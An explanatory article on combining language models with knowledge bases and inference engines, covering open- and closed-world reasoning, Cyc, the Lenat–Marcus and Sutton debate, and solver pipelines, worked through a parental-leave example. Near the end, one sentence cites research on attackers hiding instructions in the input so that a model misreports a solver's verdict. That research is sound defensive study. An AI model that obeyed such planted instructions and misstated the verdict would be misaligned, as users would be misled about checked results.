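# Combining Knowledge Bases and Inference Engines with Language Models

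## What does each half of the system do?

A system that combines a language model with a knowledge base and an inference engine divides the work of language processing among them. The language model, a program that produces text by estimating which words are likely to come next, handles input and output in ordinary language. The knowledge base stores, in a formal language, the explicit facts and rules that the system treats as true. The inference engine uses fixed rules to work out what follows from them. Supporters expect such a system to make fewer false statements than a language model alone and to cost less to run.

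The wider field is called neurosymbolic AI. "Neuro" refers to the neural networks inside language models, and "symbolic" to programs that manipulate explicit symbols. Parts of the field are already routine. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) describes solvers, theorem provers and proof checkers as tools that extend today's leading language models during both training and use.

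### The language model

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. Their illustration starts from "So long and thanks for". The model assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, the program draws one word at random in line with these probabilities, adds it to the end and starts again. After "all", the word "the" has a probability of 0.77, so the continuation "all the" has 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The same multiplication, carried on to the last word, gives a probability to every possible text. (The real units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words.)

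The probabilities come from a neural network, essentially a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During pretraining, the network predicts each next word in an enormous body of text, and the training program adjusts the weights after each error. The weights come to encode facts as well as grammar, because the network needs the name "Virginia Woolf" to complete a sentence about who wrote *A Room of One's Own*. Jurafsky and Martin list three later stages: practice at following instructions, training on pairs of better and worse responses, and training on puzzles in mathematics, logic or law that have a clear right answer. The puzzles train the model to reason in several steps, often by writing out its reasoning in ordinary language before it answers, which is called a chain of thought. Describing a current model as only predicting the next word therefore gives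 a poor idea of what it can do.

A language model's facts are spread across its weights, and nobody can print them as a list. Suchanek and Holzenberger (2024), in *Knowledge-Based Language Models*, give this as one of the main reasons to store facts outside the model. An auditor cannot check the model fact by fact, and retraining it on a correction does not guarantee that the correction will hold when someone words the question differently. They also argue that probabilities don't suit a parts list, since a screw either belongs to the airplane or does not.

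A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a language model presents as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Kalai's birthday three times in May 2025, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates. They explain that birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot infer one that rarely appears in its training text. If a fifth of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong after pretraining, even if the text contains no errors. They argue that some hallucinations persist through later training because most tests award a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", which makes guessing the better strategy.

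### The knowledge base and the inference engine

A knowledge base stores each fact as a separate entry that someone can find, correct or delete. One common form is the knowledge graph, which stores facts as entities joined by labelled relations, such as Santiago – capital of – Chile. Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues (2020) note in *Knowledge Graphs* that researchers still dispute the term's exact definition. They define it broadly as a graph of data meant to accumulate and convey knowledge of the real world.

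A single relation of this kind cannot express "all capitals are cities", because that statement covers every capital. The graph needs rules or an ontology to express it. An ontology is the formal vocabulary of a knowledge base, made up of its classes, its relations and the constraints on them. Hogan and colleagues stress that it sets a convention. One ontology may define an event as having exactly one venue and one starting time, which excludes the Olympics, while another may allow several of each. Neither is wrong, but a program will reach different conclusions depending on which one it reasons with.

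A program can combine the relation with the general statement to add "Santiago is a city", a fact nobody entered. *Trustworthy Domain-Specific AI for Structured Knowledge Retrieval and Reasoning* (2026) defines this formally. The graph consists of triples (*h*, *r*, *t*), each with a head entity, a relation and a tail entity, and the ontology is a theory in first-order logic. Reasoning with the ontology expands the graph to its deductive closure, which contains the original facts and every fact that follows from them and the ontology.

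The program that does this is the inference engine. Theorem provers, logic-programming systems such as Prolog, and constraint solvers are all inference engines. A solver is an inference engine that takes one formal problem at a time and returns an answer, a proof or a contradiction. An engine is sound if it derives only what follows from its input, whether or not that input is true. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, illustrate this with Cyc, a knowledge base written largely by hand over four decades. Most of Cyc's entries, such as "people love their children", are generally true but have exceptions, so sound reasoning from them produces a strong argument that may still be wrong.

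### An example: parental leave

Suppose a company's handbook contains two rules. Every full-time employee with at least 12 months' service is entitled to parental leave. Contractors are not employees. Dana is a full-time employee with 14 months' service; Lee is a contractor with 20. First-order logic, a formal language with objects, properties, relations and the quantifiers "all" and "some", can express all of this in four lines:

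```
Rule 1:  ∀x ( Employee(x) ∧ FullTime(x) ∧ months(x) ≥ 12 → Entitled(x) )
Rule 2:  ∀x ( Contractor(x) → ¬Employee(x) )
Dana:    Employee(Dana) ∧ FullTime(Dana) ∧ months(Dana) = 14
Lee:     Contractor(Lee) ∧ months(Lee) = 20
```

Here ∀x means "for every x", ∧ means "and", → means "if … then", ¬ means "not", and months(x) is x's length of service in months. In a knowledge graph, the lines about Dana and Lee would be relations, and Rule 2 would belong to the ontology because it allows no member of one class to belong to the other.

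Formalization is the translation of ordinary language into lines like these, or the lines themselves. A faithful formalization keeps the meaning of the original text, but an unfaithful one may still run without errors. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a service that checks chatbot answers against company policies, and its documentation contains nearly the same rule twice. One page, *Create your Automated Reasoning policy*, gives "at least 12 months of continuous service" as an example of clear drafting. Another, *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, shows a parental-leave rule in formal logic that requires *more than* 12 months, so someone with exactly 12 months' service meets only the first condition.

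To settle Dana's case, the engine substitutes Dana for x in Rule 1, which leaves three conditions to check. Employee(Dana) and FullTime(Dana) are already in the knowledge base, and 14 ≥ 12 is true by arithmetic, so Entitled(Dana) follows. The four lines entail this conclusion, which means it must be true whenever they all are. An SMT solver suits this example, which mixes logic with numbers, because it decides whether a set of logical formulas, including arithmetic, can all be true together. The best-known SMT solver is Z3.

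Such a solver adds the opposite of the conclusion, ¬Entitled(Dana), to the premises and looks for a contradiction. If Dana is not entitled, then by Rule 1 at least one of the three conditions must fail. All three hold, so Dana must be entitled. Lenat and Marcus use this method on an everyday question, whether a person who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling, and point out that the chain of steps leading to the contradiction also explains the answer.

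A current language model would very probably answer the question about Dana correctly from the handbook alone. The engine adds a complete, checkable reason, which here consists of one rule, three facts about Dana and one comparison of numbers.

Lee's case is harder. The engine derives ¬Employee(Lee) from Rule 2, so Rule 1 does not entitle Lee to leave. But neither Entitled(Lee) nor ¬Entitled(Lee) follows, because Rule 1 gives one way to qualify and does not exclude others. Lee's own contract might or might not grant parental leave, and all four lines are true in either case. A solver has to run two tests to establish this. It adds ¬Entitled(Lee) and finds no contradiction, then adds Entitled(Lee) instead and again finds none.

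Most people reading the handbook would probably still say that Lee gets nothing, on the assumption that a handbook lists everyone who qualifies. To get the same result from the logic, somebody has to write the assumption down:

```
∀x ( Entitled(x) → Employee(x) )
```

With this fifth line, ¬Entitled(Lee) follows at once.

### Open-world and closed-world readings

Another way to get a "no" for Lee is to change how the engine treats statements it cannot prove. An open-world reading treats a statement with neither a proof nor a disproof as unknown, so the answer to "Is Lee entitled?" is "unknown". A closed-world reading treats any statement without a proof as false, so the answer is "no". Dana's answer is "yes" under both readings.

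The terms "open world" and "closed world" go back to Reiter (1977). *On Closed World Data Bases* starts with an airline's timetable. If the timetable has no entry for Air Canada flight 103 from Vancouver to Toulouse, a traveller concludes that the flight does not go there. Reiter also gives the example of a small school with four teachers, three students and four recorded facts about who teaches whom. Two of the teachers have no recorded link to student B, but the query "Who does not teach B?" returns nobody under the open-world reading, because the database contains no negative facts to prove that someone doesn't. Adding them would take eight more entries, twice as many as the positive ones, and in a larger domain the imbalance is usually far worse. Under the closed-world reading, nobody has to enter the negative facts, because they are inferred from the absence of positive ones.

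The closed-world reading assumes that the records are complete. That may well be true of a company's payroll, but it will not be true of facts collected from the web. This is one reason why the Web Ontology Language, the most widely adopted language for ontologies, takes the open-world reading, as Hogan and colleagues explain. Prolog treats "not" as "not provable", so a Prolog version of the handbook would return "no" for Lee, where a first-order theorem prover would find no proof either way. A developer who picks an engine therefore also chooses how the system treats missing facts, perhaps without noticing.

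Closed-world conclusions are also provisional. If the company adds a rule that contractors with 18 months' service qualify too, the closed-world answer for Lee changes from "no" to "yes". An open-world engine would not have answered "no" in the first place. In ordinary first-order logic, a new premise can add conclusions but never remove one.

The closed-world reading can make a consistent set of records contradict itself. Suppose the only entry about a third person, Kim, is that Kim is an employee or a contractor. The engine can prove neither alternative, so it takes both to be false, which contradicts the entry. Reiter showed that this cannot happen in a consistent knowledge base made up of Horn clauses, which are, roughly, rules and facts with no "or" in the conclusion. The handbook qualifies if we treat "has at least 12 months' service" as a simple property. Another of Reiter's results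 implies that Rule 2 makes no difference to closed-world answers. Without it, the engine would still return "no" for Lee because no entry lists Lee as an employee.

### Three ways to join the halves

In the simplest arrangement, the user's message contains the whole problem: the handbook rules, the facts about Dana and the question. The language model translates the problem into a formal language, and a solver derives the answer. The language model then puts the answer into words, and the system keeps nothing afterwards. The 2025 survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* lists first-order logic, logic programs, constraint problems and Boolean formulas as possible target languages.

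If the company already keeps its rules and staff records in a knowledge base, the language model needs to translate only the question. It turns "Can Dana take parental leave?" into the query Entitled(Dana), the engine derives the answer from the stored entries, and the language model words the reply. This is one half of the project that Suchanek and Holzenberger set out. Much of the difficulty is in matching the user's words to the right entries, which is harder when two employees are named Dana, and in recognizing when the stored data cannot answer the question.

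The engine can also come last. The language model answers freely, a second step translates its answer into logic, and a solver compares the result with stored rules. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* describes a service that works this way. The service labels a claim "valid" if the rules prove it and "invalid" if they contradict it. The four lines neither prove nor contradict "Lee can take parental leave", so that claim would get the open-world verdict "satisfiable", which means it could be true or false depending on facts not given.

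All of these designs translate ordinary language into logic, usually with a language model, and the engine's guarantee covers only the steps after that translation. AWS describes the solver's step as mathematically sound but warns customers that the translation may contain errors. Marra and colleagues make the general point that a guarantee covers what the user intended only if the formal version captures it. For example, if "at least 12 months" is translated as "more than 12 months", the engine will apply the wrong rule even though its reasoning is valid.

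Retrieval-augmented generation, a much more common technique, falls outside this family. A search program finds passages relevant to the question and adds them to the language model's prompt, and the model then writes its answer. With the handbook page and Dana's record in the prompt, the answer will usually be right, but the neural network still draws the conclusion; no program derives it by rule. Suchanek and Holzenberger consider the technique weak on questions that require combining several sources, such as which employees work in a city with no public transport. A database query can compute that list exactly, whereas after a search for passages the model has to combine them itself.

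A system that copies relations from a knowledge graph into the prompt is still doing retrieval, even though it uses a knowledge base. For Lee, such a system might answer "no" one time and "the handbook doesn't cover this" another, because no part of it determines whether the handbook is an open or a closed world.

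## Who proposes combining them, and who doubts it?

The proposal is about half a century older than ChatGPT. *A Comparative Survey of Recent Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2019) cites a 1973 paper by William Woods, whose program answered geologists' English questions about Moon rocks. It also cites a 1982 paper by David Warren and Fernando Pereira, whose program turned questions about geography into Prolog. People wrote both the grammar and the facts by hand for both programs, so the programs could easily fail on unexpected phrasing.

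Expert systems, which were popular in the 1980s, each applied hand-written if-then rules to one specialty, such as medical diagnosis, and were useless outside it. Doug Lenat began the Cyc project in 1984 to write down the common sense that these programs lacked.

IBM took a different approach with Watson, the computer that beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) reports that 20,000 past clues asked for 2,500 kinds of answer, and that the 200 most common kinds covered less than half of the clues. A team could therefore carefully write out knowledge about common kinds, such as presidents and countries, and still have none for most clues. IBM's researchers preferred to use existing text and databases.

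Watson still had symbolic parts. *Structured data and inference in DeepQA* (2012), which describes Watson's underlying software, reports that databases and ontologies covered a narrower range of questions than text did, but more precisely. They helped most in checking that a candidate answer was the right type of thing and fitted the dates and places in the clue. *Natural Language Processing With Prolog in the IBM Watson System* (2011) explains that the team also wrote its rules for matching language patterns in Prolog, partly because Prolog ran fast enough for the game. Watson thus used an inference engine for some of its language analysis, which today's proposals give to the language model.

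### Plausible but not trustworthy

ChatGPT, released in November 2022, handled ordinary language far better than any of these systems, but Lenat complained in a January 2023 email that such models train on "CONVINCINGNESS rather than CORRECTNESS". Stephen Wolfram, who quotes the email in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, had just suggested connecting ChatGPT to Wolfram|Alpha, a service that computes answers from curated data, and Lenat approved.

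Lenat was by then working with Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has argued since the 1990s for joining neural networks to symbolic programs. Marcus recalls that they had nearly 40,000 words of an unfinished study of Cyc when Lenat fell ill. Lenat wrote a shorter paper instead, which came out on 31 July 2023, about a month before he died.

In that paper, Lenat and Marcus call language models plausible but not necessarily correct. They describe a physician who asked ChatGPT for the source of a surprising answer. It cited an article that did not exist, with a real journal and the names of real researchers. When they tried ChatGPT themselves, it answered that Romeo kills himself at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, then that there was no way to know whether he dies during the play. They attribute these errors to a lack of knowledge, reasoning and models of how the world works.

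These anecdotes are about chatbots from early 2023, and current models handle the Romeo example easily. The paper also lists 16 capabilities that a general AI should have before people trust it where errors have serious consequences, and this list has dated less. Almost anyone would include some of them, such as analogy, skill with language and a sense of what other people know. The argument for a symbolic engine depends on a smaller group.

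One of these is explanation. A user should be able to keep asking "Why is that?" until the answers reach basic facts, each with a known source. Another is deduction, which includes distinguishing between failing to prove a statement and proving it false. Lee's parental leave depended on that distinction.

The demands on the formal language are stricter. "Every Swede has a king" and "Every Swede has a mother" have the same grammar, but all Swedes share one king and they do not share one mother. In logic the two sentences come apart (∃x means "there is an x such that"):

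```
∃x ∀y ( Swede(y) → KingOf(x, y) )
∀y ( Swede(y) → ∃x MotherOf(x, y) )
```

People also often talk about what others hope, fear, believe or plan, and they nest these attitudes, as in a sentence about what Ukraine hopes the United States believes about Putin's plans. A plain knowledge graph has no quantifiers and no such nesting, and Lenat and Marcus dismiss languages that limited as "baby-talk". They consider even first-order logic too weak. Cyc's language, CycL, is a higher-order logic, which allows statements about other statements.

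The list also includes revising conclusions when the system learns of an exception, weighing arguments for and against an answer when there is no proof either way, and reasoning fast enough. An expressive logic makes speed harder to achieve. Lenat and Marcus admit that nobody has a fast general method of reasoning in such a logic; Cyc instead uses more than 1,100 specialized reasoning programs.

Lenat had built Cyc to roughly this specification, so it predictably does well against the list. According to the paper, though, Cyc's knowledge is often not broad enough, its English is worse than a chatbot's, and it is often slower. Language models are strong in these three areas, which is the reason for combining them with Cyc.

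### Five ways for Cyc and a language model to cooperate

Lenat and Marcus suggest five ways for Cyc and a language model to work together. The simplest uses Cyc to reject the model's false statements. Each system would test the other by prompting it to explain the opposite of what it had just said. An answer with no logical argument behind it would be suspect, as would a deduction unlike anything people have written.

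Cyc could also be a source of truth during training. People seldom write down what everybody knows, for example that people believe cats can breathe, so it may rarely appear in a model's training text. Cyc could derive millions or billions of such statements from its rules and add them to that text. If it could process language better, it could also remove or correct false statements before the model learned from them.

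The language model would in turn help Cyc by translating English sentences into CycL as candidate entries. Cyc would tidy each candidate and check whether it could already prove or disprove it. To improve the translations, the paper suggests using Cyc's existing templates, which turn its entries into passable English. The language model would translate that English back into CycL. The correct answer is the original entry, so every entry can supply a corrected example for the model to learn from.

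As a source of inference, Cyc would take the last few statements in a conversation, work out what follows from them and pass the results to the language model to put into words. As a source of explanation, it would supply the reasons and sources behind a conclusion. Lenat and Marcus illustrate this with a Cleveland Clinic project in which statistical analysis of patients' genomes had produced many doubtful links between mutations and diseases. For each link, Cyc looked for a chain of causes that could account for it. One chain ran from a mutation through a protein and about ten further steps to early osteoporosis, and predicted slightly raised vitamin D along the way, which researchers could check in the patients' records. The project used statistics rather than a language model, but Cyc's role was the same, to look for reasons behind another program's guesses.

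Only the translation idea came with a trial on a language model. Someone asked GPT-3, a model from 2020, for a CycL sentence asking whether "you" had touched a blue object in the capital of France on 25 September 2022. GPT-3's answer looked so close to correct that it briefly amazed the Cyc team. In the notation of the parental-leave example, it comes to this:

```
∃o ( BlueObject(o) ∧ Located(o, Paris) ∧
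     ∃d ( Date(d) ∧ day(d) = 25 ∧ month(d) = 9 ∧ year(d) = 2022
          ∧ Touched(o, d) ) )
```

In the last line, "touched" wrongly links the object to the date, which the Cyc team read as saying that the date is touching the object. The person addressed as "you" appears nowhere. Several relations also had the wrong names, or the wrong number or type of arguments. An ontology that lets only physical things touch would automatically catch the mistake with the date. The missing "you" is harder to catch, because a formula can leave somebody out and still be well formed.

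Lenat and Marcus were hopeful that repairing a garbled formula, with the English sentence alongside it, might be easier for Cyc than translating the English from scratch. Brandon Colelough, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, disagrees in *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (*Scientific American*, November 2025, first published in *Nature*). He calls the formula "absolutely garbage" and sees no point in simply forcing the two kinds of system together without something to oversee when each one works. One sentence from a 2020 model isn't enough evidence to decide who is right about current systems.

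### Facts on file instead of common sense

In April 2024, Fabian Suchanek and Holzenberger, computer scientists at the Institut Polytechnique de Paris, proposed a more modest project to connect language models to the databases and knowledge graphs that organizations already keep. In their opening example, ChatGPT was told that Suchanek had won an award for work on bacterial infections, and it wrote an elaborate account of contributions he never made.

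They plan to query structured data before the model answers, then check the answer logically against either the data or a regulation it must comply with. They insist that this checking take place outside the model, because an imperfect system cannot certify its own correctness. To make the checking easier, they would ask the model to reply in simple sentences. The same tools could later extract new facts from company reports or news articles and add them to the knowledge base.

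On common sense they take almost the opposite view to Lenat and Marcus. They write that language models excel at it and that databases are usually very bad at it. They want to take definite lists, such as products, employees and proteins, away from the model. The objection that common sense is too large to write down therefore applies much less to their project. It also means that the system can be no better than its records, and they say that outdated or incomplete data would not help the model.

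In a third design, the reasoner controls the process. *The Role of Logic & Knowledge in AI*, a set of undated lecture slides from the University of Rochester, sketches a program that keeps logical formulas in a working memory and queries a language model only when it needs another fact to reach its current goal. The slides identify open problems in keeping invented facts out of the program's premises, turning informal English into usable logic, and keeping the language model updated on the reasoning's progress.

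### Why supporters expect fewer errors and lower costs

A database stores facts and returns either the matching entry or nothing. Suchanek and Holzenberger argue that neural networks are built to generalize from examples, so they will forget some facts and hallucinate others, especially about people and things that rarely appear in the training text.

Marcus (2025), in *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, gives a related explanation that dates back to a 2001 book. A database keeps a separate record for each individual. Marcus argues that a network without such records tends to apply what is true of a kind to a particular member of it. Suchanek's imaginary award fits this pattern, since many professors have won awards. On this view, looking facts up removes one cause of false statements, and checking the answer catches some of the false statements that remain.

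The argument about cost is that using a language model to look up a fact is wasteful. Suchanek and Holzenberger contrast using a model with hundreds of billions of weights with running a database query, which takes a few nanoseconds on a household computer. They add that a model that didn't have to memorize facts could be smaller, and so cheaper to train and run. d'Avila Garcez (2025), in *Neurosymbolic AI*, recommends compressing models and reusing symbolic knowledge instead of adding ever more computing power.

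Supporters also cite savings in energy and training data, mostly in robotics. In his April 2026 essay *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus points to an experiment at Tufts University in which a hybrid robot controller used nearly a hundredth of the energy of a purely neural one. Jiayuan Mao, then at MIT, told *Nature* that a purely neural system needed 700,000 examples to answer questions about the positions of objects with 99% accuracy, while a hybrid needed a tenth as many.

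### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument against combining them is a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). Rich Sutton, who later shared the 2024 Turing Award, concludes from 70 years of AI research that general methods which exploit computing power win in the end, by a large margin. He attributes this to the falling price of computation. Researchers who treat their computing power as fixed can improve a program only by adding human knowledge. But over a slightly longer period than a typical project, far more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake the others.

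In each of Sutton's examples, built-in knowledge helped at first, which satisfied the researchers, but progress later levelled off. Chess researchers tried to capture human understanding of the game, but the program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive search. Search also succeeded in Go some 20 years later, combined with learning from games a program played against itself. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook systems that contained knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract.

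Sutton also objects in principle to "building in how we think we think". He argues that the world is endlessly complex, so developers should build in methods for discovering things rather than what people have already discovered. Cyc is almost exactly what he warns against, although his essay does not mention it. In 2025 Sutton told *Nature* that the lesson still holds and that adding a symbolic, more hand-made element "is probably a mistake".

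Other prominent researchers have objected to the very idea of hybrids. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, compared them in 2018 to adding electricity to a petrol engine instead of building an electric car, according to Marcus, a longtime opponent of his. Scientific American reports that Yann LeCun, another pioneer, has called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn.

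Wolfram, who admires Lenat's persistence, makes the most specific version of the argument with some regret. Language models contain no explicit logic but often seem to use it. Wolfram thinks they learned it much as Aristotle did, from patterns in what people say, and picked up a great deal of common sense the same way. A language model could now probably generate many of the statements that Cyc's staff wrote by hand. If so, common sense does not need structured logic underneath, though Wolfram allows that the learned version may be immensely less efficient and perhaps less reliable. For serious computation, however, Wolfram thinks a language model should call a separate tool, of the kind Wolfram's company sells.

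Leslie Kaelbling, a roboticist at MIT, makes a similar distinction. She uses symbolic methods wherever they make robots better, but considers Cyc's attempt to turn common sense into mathematics "almost surely a bad idea", because most everyday rules have too many exceptions.

These objections apply much more strongly to some designs than to others. Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that keep improving with more computation, and an inference engine is a search program that looks for a chain of steps from premises to conclusion. His argument therefore applies mainly to hand-written knowledge that a program could have discovered for itself. A model that has never been given the staff records can't discover Dana's 14 months of service, however much computation it uses, and the company can change its leave rules at any time. Sutton's argument leaves Suchanek and Holzenberger's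 project largely intact but weakens the case for Lenat's goal of writing down common sense.

### Are tool-using models already hybrids?

Supporters reply that Sutton's own examples are hybrids. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that defeated a Go grandmaster, used a neural network to pick out promising moves in an explicit tree of possibilities too large to search in full. Stockfish, the best chess program, also pairs a neural network with a tree of legal moves. Sutton counts search as a general method and Marcus counts it as symbolic AI, so both sides can cite these programs as evidence.

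Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, also argue that more data and computing power will not supply some things users need, such as a guarantee that a rule will never be broken. A neural network works with probabilities, so it may break a rule even after being trained on it. Belle and Marcus cite studies from 2022 to 2025 in which language models failed at planning and at following procedures exactly. Newer models have made much of that evidence outdated, but the argument about guarantees does not depend on it, because a model that almost always obeys a rule still differs from a program that cannot break it.

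Marcus claims that the industry has quietly conceded. In 2023 OpenAI gave ChatGPT a "code interpreter", which lets the model write programs in Python that an ordinary computer then runs. Marcus sees this as putting programs inside the system, exactly what Hinton had called a mistake. François Chollet, a machine-learning researcher, agrees that a language model with a code interpreter is neurosymbolic. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, the company's own chart showed much higher scores on a hard exam with such tools than without them.

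In April 2026, Marcus extended the claim to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*. The agent's leaked source code included a 3,167-line file with 486 branch points, which Marcus likens to classical symbolic AI. He concludes that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling. The leak can't support that conclusion, because it shows that a large conventional program surrounds the model, as one does in most software products, but not how much of the improvement comes from that program and how much from a stronger model.

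Marcus doesn't claim that hybrids solve every problem. In the 2025 essay, he acknowledges that o3, an OpenAI model that could call Python, hallucinated more than its predecessor o1. Belle and Marcus call the approach probably necessary but not sufficient. In a footnote, they mention but don't settle a dispute about whether a Python interpreter counts as neurosymbolic in the same way as a logical solver.

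If the rule is stored in a knowledge base, the company can check its wording once, and the engine will apply the same condition to every employee until somebody changes it. A language model with a Python interpreter could also settle Dana's case exactly, by writing a short program that compares 14 with 12. But the model would rewrite the rule each time from its reading of the handbook, and it might write the condition differently another time, for example as "more than 12".

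## How is a problem in plain language turned into logic and solved?

A language model that settles Dana's case with a Python program still has to work out which comparisons to make and in what order. *SatLM* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) splits problem-solving into parsing (reading the text), planning (choosing the steps) and execution (carrying them out). A model does all three when it answers with a chain of thought, and leaves only the execution to the computer when it writes a Python program. A solver does the planning as well as the execution, so the model only has to state what is true and what the user wants to know.

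*Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) built this idea into a pipeline that later systems follow. A language model translates the problem into logic, a solver derives a result, and an interpreter turns the result into an answer. The interpreter can be a few fixed rules or the language model again.

### From sentences to formulas

The system first needs a formal language, because each solver accepts only certain ones. The parental-leave handbook combines statements about everyone with a comparison of numbers, so it suits the SMT solver Z3.

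The next step is to choose the vocabulary. The handbook problem needs four properties (Employee, FullTime, Contractor and Entitled) and one function, months, and every formula has to use the same names. If the rule concludes Entitled(x) but the question "Can Dana take leave?" becomes CanTakeLeave(Dana), the solver will find no proof, because nothing connects the two names. To prevent this, *Know Your Limits* (2026), which applies the pipeline to contracts, has the model match up equivalent expressions before it translates them. *VeriTrans* (Liu and Srivastva, 2026) puts a fixed list of permitted symbols in the prompt.

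The model then translates one sentence at a time. Ye and colleagues had it write each sentence as a comment above its formula, which made the translations more accurate. He and Wang (2025), in *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?*, use the same layout. After a few lines that declare the vocabulary, a Z3 program for Dana's case looks like this:

```
# Every full-time employee with at least 12 months' service
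# is entitled to parental leave.
s.add(ForAll(x, Implies(And(Employee(x), FullTime(x), months(x) >= 12),
                        Entitled(x))))
# Contractors are not employees.
s.add(ForAll(x, Implies(Contractor(x), Not(Employee(x)))))
# Dana is a full-time employee with 14 months' service.
s.add(Employee(Dana), FullTime(Dana), months(Dana) == 14)
# Is Dana entitled to leave? (Add the denial.)
s.add(Not(Entitled(Dana)))
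s.check()
```

The solver can use only what the program contains, and people leave a great deal unsaid. In an example from *LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023), the problem includes the rule that any person who reads a book gains knowledge and the fact that Harry read *Walden*. The translation left out the fact that Harry is a person, so the prover could not conclude that he gained knowledge. *Know Your Limits* tells the model to write out such background assumptions as extra formulas.

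### Proof by refutation

The last formula in the program is the negation of the conclusion. If the solver finds that this negation contradicts the premises, it has proved that Dana is entitled. Logicians call this proof by refutation.

Prover9, the first-order theorem prover that both Logic-LM and LINC use, does this by resolution, a method from 1965. It first rewrites each premise as a clause, which is a list of alternatives joined by "or" (written ∨). "If A then B" means the same as "not A, or B", so Rule 1 becomes line 1 below. The prover then looks for two clauses, one containing a statement and the other its denial. It removes the statement and its denial and joins what remains into a new clause.

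```
1.  ¬Employee(x) ∨ ¬FullTime(x) ∨ ¬(months(x) ≥ 12) ∨ Entitled(x)

Rule 1
2.  Employee(Dana)                        fact
3.  FullTime(Dana)                        fact
4.  months(Dana) = 14                     fact
5.  ¬Entitled(Dana)                       denial of the conclusion
6.  ¬Employee(Dana) ∨ ¬FullTime(Dana) ∨ ¬(months(Dana) ≥ 12)

from 1 and 5, with x = Dana
7.  ¬FullTime(Dana) ∨ ¬(months(Dana) ≥ 12)

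from 2 and 6
8.  ¬(months(Dana) ≥ 12)                  from 3 and 7
9.  ¬(14 ≥ 12)                            from 4 and 8
10. contradiction                         by arithmetic
```

The proof does not use Rule 2. For the last step, a pure first-order prover would need 14 ≥ 12 as an additional premise, whereas an SMT solver has arithmetic built in. Z3 searches differently but reaches the same result. It returns "unsat" (unsatisfiable), which means that no situation makes all the formulas true. The system translates this as "yes".

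The same procedure finds no contradiction for Lee, the contractor with 20 months' service. The denial ¬Entitled(Lee) and Rule 1 give a clause like line 6, meaning that Lee is not an employee, or is not full-time, or has less than 12 months' service. Rule 2 proves that Lee is not an employee, which makes the clause true and leaves nothing to cancel. Z3 returns "sat" and can print a situation that fits every formula, in which Lee is a contractor, has 20 months' service and gets no leave.

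This result shows only that Lee *might* not be entitled, so the system also tests the claim itself, Entitled(Lee). Z3 again reports "sat", and the answer is "unknown". The two tests together have four possible outcomes:

| Premises plus the denial | Premises plus the claim | Answer | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | No contradiction | True | "Dana is entitled to leave" |
| No contradiction | Contradiction | False | "Lee is an employee" |
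| No contradiction | No contradiction | Unknown | "Lee is entitled to leave" |
| Contradiction | Contradiction | The premises contradict each other | Any claim, if the handbook both grants and refuses Dana leave |

The last row is a reason to run both tests even when the first finds a contradiction. Contradictory premises entail every statement, so a system that ran only the first test would, given them, answer "yes" to any question.

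"Unknown" can also mean that the solver ran out of time. If a conclusion follows from first-order premises, a suitable prover will eventually find a proof, but no program can detect every case where no proof exists. Developers therefore set a time limit. If a system returns "unknown" when the limit expires, the premises may not settle the question, or the solver may have needed more time.

Other questions need only one of the tests. On the American law school admission test, test-takers pick the option that must be true, must be false, could be true or could be false. In *Draft-and-Prune*, Ni, Liang and colleagues (2026) match each of these wordings to a solver check. An option must be true if adding its denial to the premises gives a contradiction, and it could be true if adding the option itself gives none. "Lee is entitled to leave" could be true and could be false.

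A simple rule that maps "proved" to "yes" may be enough to put the result into words, but sometimes the result needs some interpretation. Logic-LM's solver might return 1, 2 and 3 for a convertible, a tractor and a minivan, and the answer would be that the convertible is the oldest. If a language model writes this final sentence, the solver's guarantee does not cover it. *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (2026) studies what happens when an attacker hides instructions in the input to make the model misreport the solver's verdict.

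### Which engine suits which problem?

Logic-programming systems suit problems that consist of chained if-then rules. To answer the query Entitled(Dana), Prolog looks for a rule whose conclusion is Entitled, then tries to prove each of the rule's conditions in turn, using other rules if necessary. Datalog is a simpler relative of Prolog whose programs always finish. It works well for deriving everything that follows from a large set of records, such as finding all staff who qualify for leave from their employment records.

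Answer set programming, a third kind of logic programming, handles rules with exceptions. Ishay and Lee (2026), in *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, give the example that birds fly unless there is evidence that they are penguins. The company could write a similar rule for contractors:

```
-entitled(X) :- contractor(X), not leave_in_contract(X).
```

The minus sign means "false" and "not" means "there is no proof that", so the line means that a contractor is not entitled to leave unless there is proof that the contract grants it. Lee now gets a definite "no", which no longer holds if someone adds the fact that Lee's contract includes leave. The developer has taken a closed-world reading only of what contracts grant, and can leave other questions open. Ordinary first-order logic can't express such a default directly, because adding a premise never removes a conclusion. In a preliminary comparison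 by Ishay and Lee, translating problems with exceptions and conflicting rules into answer set programs worked much better than translating them for an SMT solver.

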